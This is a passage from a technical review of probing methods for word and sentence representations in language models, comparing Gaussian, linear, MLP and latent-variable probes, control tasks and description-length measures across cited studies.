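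A probe based on a normal distribution doesn't need retraining for each subset of dimensions. If some dimensions are ignored, the rest still follow a normal distribution, called a marginal, whose parameters can be taken directly from the original ones. For example, if a distribution over three dimensions has the mean (2, 0, 5), the marginal for the first and third has the mean (2, 5), and its covariance matrix is the original with the second row and column deleted. The researchers could therefore fit each probe once on all dimensions and then score any subset. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut, because the right weight for one dimension depends on which others are present. In the earlier example, the right weight for x₂ is −0.8 when x₁ is included but zero without it.

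They applied the method to 36 languages, using word vectors from fastText and from the last layer of multilingual BERT. The words came from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotation. They fit the probe on one part of each treebank, selected dimensions on another and measured the result on a third. They left out attribute values with fewer than 100 different words in any part. Their main score is the estimated mutual information divided by the attribute's entropy, so 0 means no information about the attribute and 1 means complete information.

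Averaged over languages and attributes, the best two fastText dimensions scored 0.306, about twice as much as the best two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to 0.053. Adding dimensions helped little beyond about 10 for fastText and about 35 for BERT. In the Indic languages, however, BERT scored higher than fastText even with two dimensions. With 50 dimensions, fastText did better on most attributes, but BERT did better on animacy, gender and number.

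Individual neurons are only one kind of direction in BERT's vector space, so finding grammatical information in a few dozen of them doesn't show that BERT keeps its grammar there. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) also tests directions that mix many dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas trained a projection onto d directions together with an MLP probe and looked for the smallest d that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. For part of speech, with 45 tags, this took between 4 and 10 directions, depending on the BERT layer. When they used only individual dimensions, it took more than half of the 768. Their search removed dimensions greedily, so smaller sets may exist, and 45 tags are harder to separate than two tenses. Still, the results suggest that an attribute can occupy very few directions even when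 most of the neurons contribute to them.

The main score, normalised mutual information, also helped where accuracy was misleading. For Latin, the probe's 65% accuracy equalled the majority baseline, and its normalised mutual information was roughly zero. The probe found nothing with either fastText or BERT vectors, but this is weak evidence that the vectors lack Latin grammar because there were so few Latin training words.

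For case in several languages, the mutual information estimates rose as the search added dimensions and then fell. Adding a dimension cannot reduce the true mutual information, because the other dimensions still carry the same information, so the drop must come from the probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attributed it to dimensions that a normal distribution fits badly. They reported the highest estimate for any subset of the selected dimensions, reasoning that the vector contains at least that much information.

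### A probe trained on random subsets

In later work, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, dropped the normal distribution but kept the ability to score any subset after a single training run. They treat the subset C as a latent variable, meaning one that the data do not reveal, and average over all its possible values:

p(attribute | x) = Σ p(C) · p(attribute | C, x)

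With 768 dimensions, this sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms. The researchers approximate it by drawing five random subsets of dimensions at a time. For each subset, they set all other dimensions to zero. They train one shared set of weights across the subsets, so the weights have to work reasonably well for any subset. Training also adjusts how often each dimension is drawn. One version includes or leaves out each dimension independently, while the other, conditional Poisson sampling, draws the size of the subset first.

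The probing experiments used multilingual BERT and covered 29 combinations of language and attribute in six languages. For each subset size, they used 100 random subsets of dimensions. The table gives averages for the Gaussian probe and for the latent-variable probe with conditional Poisson sampling.

| Dimensions | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, latent-variable | Normalised information, Gaussian | Normalised information, latent-variable |
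|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 66% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 80% | 73% | −1.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 84% | 78% | −3.97 | 0.31 |
| 250 | 88% | 86% | −61.70 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 88% | 92% | −413.80 | 0.69 |
| 768 | 87% | 93% | −1,067.08 | 0.71 |

Up to 250 dimensions, the Gaussian probe is more accurate than the linear probe, but its information estimates make no sense. A negative estimate means that the probe's probabilities are worse than the class frequencies alone, without the vector. For an attribute with 1 bit of entropy, an estimate of −61.70 means an average loss of 62.70 bits per word. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while the loss also depends on how confident the probe is. At 250 dimensions, the Gaussian probe is wrong about 12% of the time, and when it is wrong it gives the correct class a probability of almost zero.

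Stańczak and colleagues attribute the Gaussian probe's strong results on small subsets of dimensions to its curved decision boundaries. The probe remains a reasonable choice for predicting labels from a few dimensions, but not for estimating bits of information from hundreds of them.

The latent-variable probe has a drawback too, since it must use one set of weights for every subset. On six attributes, a probe retrained for each subset of 50 dimensions averaged 0.36, while the latent-variable probe averaged 0.21. On the full vector, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.78 and the latent-variable probe 0.71. The latent-variable probe is useful for comparing subsets, but someone who wants only the score for the whole vector has no reason to use it.

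Most of these probes were linear. When Stańczak and colleagues gave the latent-variable probe one or two hidden layers, its score at 500 dimensions rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Hernandez and Andreas found that linear probes performed only slightly worse than MLP probes. A weighted sum seems to recover most of what these probes can find, which is surprising because the networks themselves have many nonlinear steps.

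### Why a weighted sum is often enough

The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in their vector space. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, express this by writing a vector as the sum of one component for each concept present in the input.

If that were exactly true of tense, the past-tense vectors would be the present-tense vectors shifted by a fixed amount, provided that topic, length and everything else were equally distributed in both classes. The difference in means, which the mass-mean probe computes, would equal the shift. The two classes would also have the same covariance, so the Gaussian probe's second covariance matrix would add only estimation error.

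The hypothesis is hard to test in its general form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features a network uses are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and GRUs, a type of recurrent network, can represent a token's position in concentric layers. These layers resemble the tense example with variances of 1 and 9, in that only distance from the centre matters. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are linear.

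Lee and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim about one feature, in one layer of one model, on one dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some weighted sum of the layer's activations, plus a constant, predicts it with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. Even the wording of the labels can decide whether a linear probe succeeds. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes on the same boards for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

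A plain sum of concepts cannot fully represent a sentence because, like an average of static word vectors, it does not record who did what to whom. Zhang and McCoy use an older proposal, the tensor product representation, which combines each word (a filler) with its position in the structure (a role) before adding everything up. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table of products, and the sentence's representation is the sum of the tables for all the pairs.

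Let the filler vectors be (1, 2) for "linguist" and (3, −1) for "chef", and the role vectors (1, 0) for subject and (1, 1) for object. For "the linguist will visit the chef", leaving out the verb, the sum of the two filler-role tables has the rows (4, 3) and (1, −1). The vector (1, −1) recovers the subject because its dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. Its dot products with the two rows are 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, which give the vector for "linguist". This recovery is linear because it uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Comparing the result with the vector of every known word is also linear, so the two steps together make a linear probe.

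A real encoding transforms the table with a further linear map W and a constant, which the probe first has to undo approximately. Zhang and McCoy tested this on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted filler vectors, role vectors and W to the sentence encodings, then calculated probes from these without training them to predict subjects or objects. On EmbeddingGemma, a sentence-embedding model, the calculated probe identified the subject in 100% of test sentences and a trained linear probe in 99.8%. On ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%.

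If encodings have this structure, linear probes succeed because of how the vectors are built. The evidence so far comes from sentences that all follow one fixed pattern, and the researchers knew every role in advance. Ordinary text includes subordinate clauses, missing objects and sentences with several verbs. Zhang and McCoy leave these structures to future work.

Zhang and McCoy also found a case in which linear probes do badly. A GRU learned to reverse sequences of six tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 20, with no errors on the test set, but a trained linear probe identified the first token from the network's final encoder state only 59% of the time. When they replaced that state with their filler-role approximation, the network still produced the right output for 99.96% of the sequences. The state must therefore encode the first token in a form that the rest of the network can use but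 a linear probe cannot fully recover.

With an LSTM on the same task, the trained probe identified the first token 66% of the time and the calculated probe did so 76% of the time. Both probes are linear, so training did not find the best weighted sum. A low score from one trained linear probe can therefore understate what even linear probes can recover.

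## Experiments where the choice of probe changed the conclusion

The main results in the 2018 benchmark by Conneau and colleagues come from MLP probes, but an appendix repeats most of them with logistic regression. Both sets of results use the same sentence encodings and training sentences, so differences in accuracy come from the probe. The MLP had a hidden layer of 50, 100 or 200 units, and the researchers used the validation set to choose the size for each task.

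### One encoder before and after training

The table gives accuracies for two versions of a BiLSTM, a network that reads each sentence forwards and backwards and then takes the maximum in each dimension. The untrained version has random weights, and the trained one learned to translate English into French. The WC task is missing because Conneau and colleagues used only logistic regression for it.

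| Task | Logistic regression, untrained | Logistic regression, trained | MLP, untrained | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 66.2% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 80.1% |
| TreeDepth | 43.1% | 45.7% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| TopConst | 68.8% | 80.5% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| BShift | 70.3% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Tense | 88.7% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| SubjNum | 84.6% | 88.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| ObjNum | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
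| SOMO | 73.0% | 69.9% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| CoordInv | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% |

For the trained encoder, switching from a linear probe to an MLP adds 1.7 points on Tense, 3.6 on CoordInv and 6.0 on TreeDepth. The gain on Tense is too small to change the conclusion about that property. Conneau and colleagues concluded that a linear probe can extract most of the properties, and that the gains over 3 points occur on the tasks that arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

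Comparisons between encoders depend more on the choice of probe. On SOMO, where the probe has to detect a replaced word, logistic regression scores 73.0% on the untrained encoder and 69.9% on the trained one. With 10,000 test sentences, that difference is almost five times its standard error, so a researcher using only this probe would conclude that learning to translate made the encodings less informative about replaced words. With the MLP, the two encoders score almost the same, 73.3% and 73.2%.

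Both results can be correct, because training seems to have left the information in the vector but changed some of it into a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

The same thing happens across the other training objectives. Conneau and colleagues tested eight versions of this BiLSTM on SOMO. With the MLP, seven of them score between 73.2% and 73.6%, and the eighth, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores 62.1%. With logistic regression, the same seven range from 68.6% to 73.0%. The researchers suggested that this network's architecture already provides whatever it captures about SOMO, and that further training doesn't help much. The logistic regression scores give little support for that conclusion because they vary more across training objectives.

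On CoordInv, training on translation improves accuracy by 2.7 points with a logistic regression probe and by 7.1 points with an MLP probe. On Tense, it lowers accuracy by 0.9 points with logistic regression and raises it by 0.3 points with the MLP, but these differences are too small to support a conclusion either way.

On SOMO, logistic regression scores 50.3% on averages of static word vectors, which is chance, and the MLP scores 54.2%. The MLP's score is more than eight standard errors above chance, although the paper describes this encoder as performing randomly on the task. On SentLen, logistic regression scores 54.8% and the MLP scores 66.6%. The MLP probably does better there because an average over many words varies less than an average over a few, so long sentences lie closer to the overall mean. An MLP can use this difference in spread, but logistic regression can't because it only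 computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

One apparent reversal in these results is unreliable. On SOMO, a convolutional encoder trained on French scores below its untrained version with logistic regression but above it with the MLP. However, the paper gives the untrained version identical scores with both probes on nine of the ten tasks, including SOMO. Only the WC scores should match, so the other identical scores probably come from a single probe by mistake.

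### Which encoder comes out best

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of classifier and the amount of training data change the ranking of encoders. They compared seven sentence encoders, from averaged word vectors to BERT, on nine English tasks. They trained four classifiers (logistic regression, an MLP, naive Bayes and a random forest) on six amounts of data, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, which gives 24 versions of the same comparison.

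The table shows, for each pair of classifiers, the correlation between the seven encoders' scores under one and their scores under the other, averaged over the nine tasks. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Classifiers | Lowest across data sizes | Average across data sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.48 | 0.79 |
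| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Naive Bayes and random forest | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Naive Bayes and MLP | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes and logistic regression | −0.06 | 0.20 |

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. Eger and colleagues set every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero. With only seven encoders, that removes any correlation weaker than about 0.55, so moderate agreement counts as none. But the rule applied to every pair, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap between naive Bayes and the rest is so large.

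The amount of training data also affected how the encoders compared. When Eger and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed only the number of training sentences, the average correlation between the encoders' scores at different sizes was between 0.80 and 0.85 for three of the classifiers and below 0.7 for naive Bayes. Results from 2,000 and from 100,000 sentences agreed least with the others, although 100,000 is the standard size in the 2018 benchmark. Class balance could also change the encoders' order. When Eger and colleagues made one class five or ten times as common as the other in a side experiment with logistic regression, the encoders' scores for subject number and for active or passive voice typically had no correlation with their scores on balanced data.

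Eger and colleagues looked for the settings whose rankings of encoders agreed with those of most other settings. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences came first, ahead of the same probe with 20,000. They warn that falling in this "region of stability" does not make a ranking correct. The result depends on which probes are compared, and logistic regression and a small MLP are similar methods, so their rankings are likely to agree. They also identified the region using only English. When they applied the top setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the encoders' scores mostly showed little or no correlation with those for English.

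Of the classifiers in this experiment, Naive Bayes is the closest to a Gaussian probe. It treats the dimensions of a vector as independent within each class, and for continuous numbers the usual version fits a normal distribution to each dimension. This version is a Gaussian probe with diagonal covariance matrices. Eger and colleagues don't specify in the paper which version they used.

Ignoring covariance can make a probe less accurate, as in the earlier example with two correlated numbers. This may be why naive Bayes agreed poorly with the other classifiers. If so, a full Gaussian probe, which models covariance, might behave quite differently. No published study appears to have compared a full Gaussian probe with a linear one on the same sentence encodings. The direct comparisons all use word vectors.

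### Separating the probe from the neurons

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) provides the most detailed comparison. It examines methods that rank a network's neurons (the individual dimensions of its vectors) by how much information they carry about an attribute. Researchers usually judge a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy, which depends on both which neurons the probe receives and how well it uses them.

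Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by giving each probe neurons that another method had chosen. They compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking uses the size of a linear probe's weights.
- The Gaussian ranking uses the greedy search of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.
- The third, which they call Probeless, involves no classifier and ranks neurons by the difference between the class averages.

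They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking, which made seven in total. They then trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on up to 150 neurons from each ranking, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. These combinations covered nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT.

The results were as hoped in almost half of the combinations. For example, with both probes, for definiteness in Bulgarian (the difference between "a house" and "the house") in layer 7, every ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking.

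For part of speech in Hindi, in layer 12, the Gaussian probe was so accurate that the neuron ranking hardly mattered. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those ranked worst, than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. Someone who tested each probe only with its own ranking would conclude that the Gaussian method found better neurons, when most of the advantage came from the classifier.

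The opposite happened for animacy in Russian in layer 2, where the Gaussian probe's accuracy soon stopped rising, then fell below the majority baseline. The linear probe did better with random neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its best ones. A researcher who had tried only the Gaussian probe could have concluded that this layer contains almost no information about animacy. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the failure to a lack of informative dimensions that are normally distributed, a problem Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already noticed.

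Across all 156 combinations, the Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe on small sets of neurons. It was significantly better for six of the seven rankings with 10 neurons, and for five with 50 or 150 neurons. But when each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian probe's advantage was gone by 150 neurons, fewer than in the later experiment by Stańczak and colleagues.

The Gaussian probe was also less selective, meaning that it did comparatively well even when each word had a random label. This suggests that it had partly memorised each word's label. Memorising helps most with part of speech, because pronouns, articles and other function words are few and frequent. Accordingly, most of the part-of-speech combinations followed the Hindi pattern.

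The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking of neurons than with its own when it used few neurons, but less accurate when it used more. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this is because a greedy search misses more good combinations as the set grows, and because the Gaussian method overlooks informative neurons whose values are not normally distributed.

The ranking method also affects whether languages seem to share neurons. In the Probeless ranking, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed such consistency across languages.

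### Changing the neurons instead of reading them

Antverg and Belinkov then tested the rankings without a probe. They changed the top-ranked neurons and recorded which word the network predicted. If the neurons carry tense in a form the network uses, changing them should turn "makes" into "made", not "make" or "prepared". They measured the share of predictions that kept the dictionary word but changed the attribute.

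Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In layer 2, the researchers could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the output. When they zeroed far more, most of the errors were meaningless punctuation. Moving the neurons towards the average of the other class worked much better. How far each neuron moved depended on its rank, with the top neuron moving by eight times the difference between the class averages. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, while setting them to zero produced it in none.

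The table shows results for layer 12, with the number of neurons at which the effect levelled off in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking came last here, although it had been the best at choosing small sets of neurons for probes. In the full results for English, Spanish and French, it had a smaller effect than the linear ranking in 20 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, an equal effect in two and a larger effect in two. It also did worst in XLM-R, a second multilingual model. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can find and the information the network uses overlap but are not the same.

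However, the test favors the Probeless ranking because it shifts neurons by the difference between class averages, the same measure Probeless uses to rank them. The Gaussian ranking can also select neurons whose spread, or whose variation with other neurons, differs between classes, and shifting their averages does not turn one class into the other. Some of the Gaussian ranking's poor result may come from this mismatch rather than from selecting neurons that the network ignores.

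### From words to sentences

All of these results concern vectors of single words. The Hindi pattern is the least likely to carry over to sentence encodings, because it depends on the same words appearing with the same label in training and testing. Whole sentences rarely repeat, and in the Tense data of Conneau and colleagues, no main-verb form appears in both training and testing.

The Russian pattern is harder to avoid, because pooling does not guarantee normally distributed classes. Averaging could help somewhat, since sums of many varied terms tend towards a normal distribution, but taking the maximum or the last token does not help in this way. Having to estimate many covariances is a problem for sentence encodings too.

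Recent evidence from sentence encodings also suggests that a good score does not show that the right neurons were selected. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using the last token's vectors joined across all layers. They selected a small share of the neurons with a method that sets most weights to zero. A probe with only about ten selected neurons worked well, but probes with the same number of random neurons also performed above chance. The selected neurons had the largest advantage when the sets were smallest. Someone who tested only the selected neurons could mistake widely spread information for information stored in a few places.

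### Linear and MLP probes in recent models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared a linear probe with an MLP probe on word vectors from 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. In separate tasks, the probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word, such as "walk" for "walked".

For inflection, the type of probe made little difference. The linear probe was more than 90% accurate at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was 80% to 90% accurate. For lexemes, the linear probe's accuracy fell in deeper layers. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, it dropped from 91% to 31%, while accuracy on inflection never fell below 93% at the depths reported.

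The MLP recovered slightly more of the lexemes than the linear probe at most depths, but it was less selective, so which probe is better depends on whether they are judged by accuracy or selectivity. Turkish was again an exception, because in several model families the MLP was more selective, especially for lexemes.

Li and Subramani conclude that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but their comparison of linear and MLP probes supports this only weakly. If the information had merely become nonlinear, the MLP should have recovered much of what the linear probe lost, and it recovered little. Its hidden layer had just 64 units, which may be too few to distinguish many lexemes, so a larger MLP might have done better. The information may also have become harder for both kinds of probe to extract.

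Sometimes different probes lead to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to find grammaticality in sentence encodings, and Li and Kim found it with the simpler difference-in-means probe. Three models appear in both papers. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on sentences they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and it worked on test sentences that linguists had constructed. Li and Kim fitted most of their probes to 1,600 sentences and required them to beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five points.

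The papers differ in their training data, layers and measures of success, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the probe. But their agreement makes it less likely that the finding depends on one classifier. It is also consistent with the classes differing mainly in their average encodings, in which case most linear probes should agree.

### When a linear fit cannot fail

A linear method can also produce a positive result for almost any data. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested 40 relations between words, such as singular and plural or country and language. They joined the vectors of two words and looked for a matrix that maps every related pair to zero and every unrelated pair to a vector of length at least 1. They found a perfect solution for inflection and word formation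 in all three models. The average error for relations of meaning was between 0.45 and 0.92, and they concluded that models encode these relations less linearly.

The perfect scores are weak evidence. Each of these relations had about 100 to 200 related pairs, while even the shortest joined vectors had 600 dimensions. The related pairs therefore leave hundreds of directions unused, and a matrix that uses only those directions maps every related pair to zero. If the relation is one-to-one, the unrelated pairs generally have some component in those directions, so multiplying the matrix by a large enough number moves them as far from zero as required. A random one-to-one pairing of the same words would normally pass too. The paper reports no test on held-out pairs, which would have exposed this problem.

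The errors for relations of meaning also have a partly mechanical cause. Suppose the data list banana–yellow, banana–green and leaf–green as related, but not leaf–yellow. The joined vector for leaf–yellow equals leaf–green plus banana–yellow minus banana–green. Any matrix that maps the three related pairs to zero therefore also maps leaf–yellow to zero, whatever the word vectors are. Relations in which words have several partners produce many such conflicts, so errors on these relations don't show that the model stores them in a nonlinear form.

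Li and colleagues report making a similar mistake in a pilot for their study of how many propositions a sentence contains. They tested a linear probe on vectors for 48 sentences, leaving out one sentence at a time, and the vectors had far more than 48 dimensions. Before the test, they whitened the vectors (centred and rescaled them so that all directions have equal variance) using statistics from all 48 sentences, including the one left out.

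Centring can leak the label of the held-out sentence. It makes the 48 vectors sum to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the other 47. If a linear probe without a constant term fits those 47 labels exactly, it must predict minus their sum for the remaining sentence. When all 48 labels also sum to zero, that prediction is correct, even if the vectors contain no information about propositions.

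In the pilot, a 2025 encoder appeared far better than one from 2021, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.14 after controlling for sentence length, and whitening appeared necessary. The full study used the same type of probe, with 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, and contradicted both findings. The older encoder scored 0.49 and the larger of two recent ones scored 0.46, and whitening reduced the recent encoder's score to 0.35.

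### How the question is put

The full study's conclusions still depend on what Li and colleagues measured. Before they controlled for length, counting a sentence's tokens gave a correlation of 0.81 with its number of propositions, better than two of their three probes. Among sentences of equal length, where counting tokens is useless, the probes put pairs in the right order 67% to 71% of the time. The raw correlations make the probes look unnecessary, but the equal-length comparison shows that the encodings contain information about propositions beyond sentence length.

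Li and colleagues also asked whether a sentence's encoding shows if the sentence contains a particular proposition. They concluded that it does not, and that encodings therefore contain the number of propositions but not their identity, at least in linear form. But they trained no probe on the encodings to test for a particular proposition, as they had done with thousands of sentences to recover the number. They relied instead on geometric measures, such as the cosine similarity between the sentence and the proposition, which they had first tried on 48 sentences.

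Two of the membership results are hard to reconcile. The cosine similarity between a sentence and a proposition was about 0.7, whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence. In a second test, the researchers tried to rebuild the sentence's encoding from a weighted sum of its propositions' encodings and reported that 94% to almost 100% of it remained unexplained. But a single proposition with a cosine of 0.7 would leave at most about 71% of the vector's length unexplained. The second test may have used whitened vectors, and whitening with so few sentences can make vectors almost perpendicular whether or not they are related. A probe trained on pairs of sentence and proposition encodings would be a fairer test of membership.

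## When the probe learns the attribute instead of reading it

A probe can get information about an attribute from both the vector and the labels in its training data. Even if a vector records only which word it stands for, a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that "dog" is usually a noun and "walked" usually a verb, and so predict parts of speech well. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested a lookup table built from training labels. It gave the right part of speech for 86% of words in English, 87% in Finnish and 72% in Marathi.

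A probe that can learn more rules for assigning labels has greater capacity. A high-capacity probe can compute an attribute by combining other properties in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe a likely case. "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." counts as a singular proper noun, but their MLP probe often labelled such words as plural. A linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined evidence that the word was plural with evidence that it was a name.

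A test set reveals when a probe has only memorised its training examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), most of the MLP probes that learned something from their training data failed on new examples. But a probe that has learned each word's usual tag can still do well on the test set, because the same words appear in the test sentences.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much of this knowledge a probe can hold. They started from part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text in which each word has one of 45 tags. They then assigned each distinct word a random tag, choosing common tags more often, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, it is labeled an adjective in every sentence, while "ran" may be labeled a preposition.

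Grammatical knowledge doesn't help a probe predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember the word's tag. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity. The table shows results for vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
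|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP has more than a million weights and the linear probe about 46,000. The extra weights add 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags, so the large MLP had far more capacity than it needed. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help here, as the large MLP with dropout reached 93.4% on the random tags.

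The linear probe memorises too, since 71.2% is far above what guessing among 45 tags would give. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have got the real tags by memorising, not that it did. A probe that is bad at memorising words may still compute the attribute from other properties, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the vector genuinely encodes the attribute.

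Selectivity also depends on the vector. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from second-layer vectors, so probes there rely less on word identity. By the same reasoning, vectors that make words easy to tell apart lower every probe's selectivity, even if they also mark part of speech clearly.

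*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone.

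Li and Subramani found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, and took the low lexeme selectivity as a sign that probes rely on surface correlations. But a lexeme such as "walk" has only a few forms. Learning which lexeme each form belongs to is therefore nearly the same as learning a random label for each form, so selectivity would be low even if the vectors represented lexemes perfectly.

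### Controls for whole sentences

The highest possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. In running text that share is high. A control task for sentence encodings would assign random labels to whole sentences, and test sentences almost never occur in the training set. Every probe, however large, would then score about 50% on random tense labels, so selectivity would be accuracy minus about 50 points.

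*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole artificial sequences in a task with a 50% baseline. Control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This control is a useful check that no information leaks from the training data into the test data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity, because a far larger probe would also have scored 50%.

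Pairs of words are an intermediate case. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) gave each pair of words a random label and noted that this control is harder than one for single words because there are more pairs to learn. A probe can therefore look more selective on pairs even though its capacity hasn't changed.

For sentences, researchers can give random labels to groups that do recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that group internal states by position. Its probes predict whether patching a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run helps the model recover the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other keeps the real labels but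 shuffles them among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they detected more than position. A study of sentence encodings could apply both controls to sentences grouped by length or main verb.

Another option is to test the probe on words it did not see in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the characters in a word, does this with a minimal linear probe and argues that it needs no control task. Conneau and colleagues' Tense data also use different main-verb forms for training and testing, but if the vectors record spelling, a probe could still learn that words ending in "-ed" are usually in the past tense.

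Capacity is easy to measure without repeated inputs. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues shuffle the labels among the training examples, train the probe and record how many of the shuffled labels it reproduces. Linear probes also have a mathematical limit. As *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) notes, a linear classifier in ten dimensions can fit every possible labelling of at most 11 points. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 4,097 points, more than twice the 1,543 sentences on which Klerings and colleagues trained their tense probes. A linear probe could have fitted any labelling of those sentences, so only the results on the test sentences provide evidence.

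### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine two people who both have the vectors. Only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the total because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

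Their online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁, θᵢ)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum is the total code length needed to send the labels y of each later block, given its vectors x.

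Suppose the tense labels of 800 sentences, each past or present, are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits with any encoding. The probe's average loss on the next three blocks is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label with encoding A, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with encoding B.

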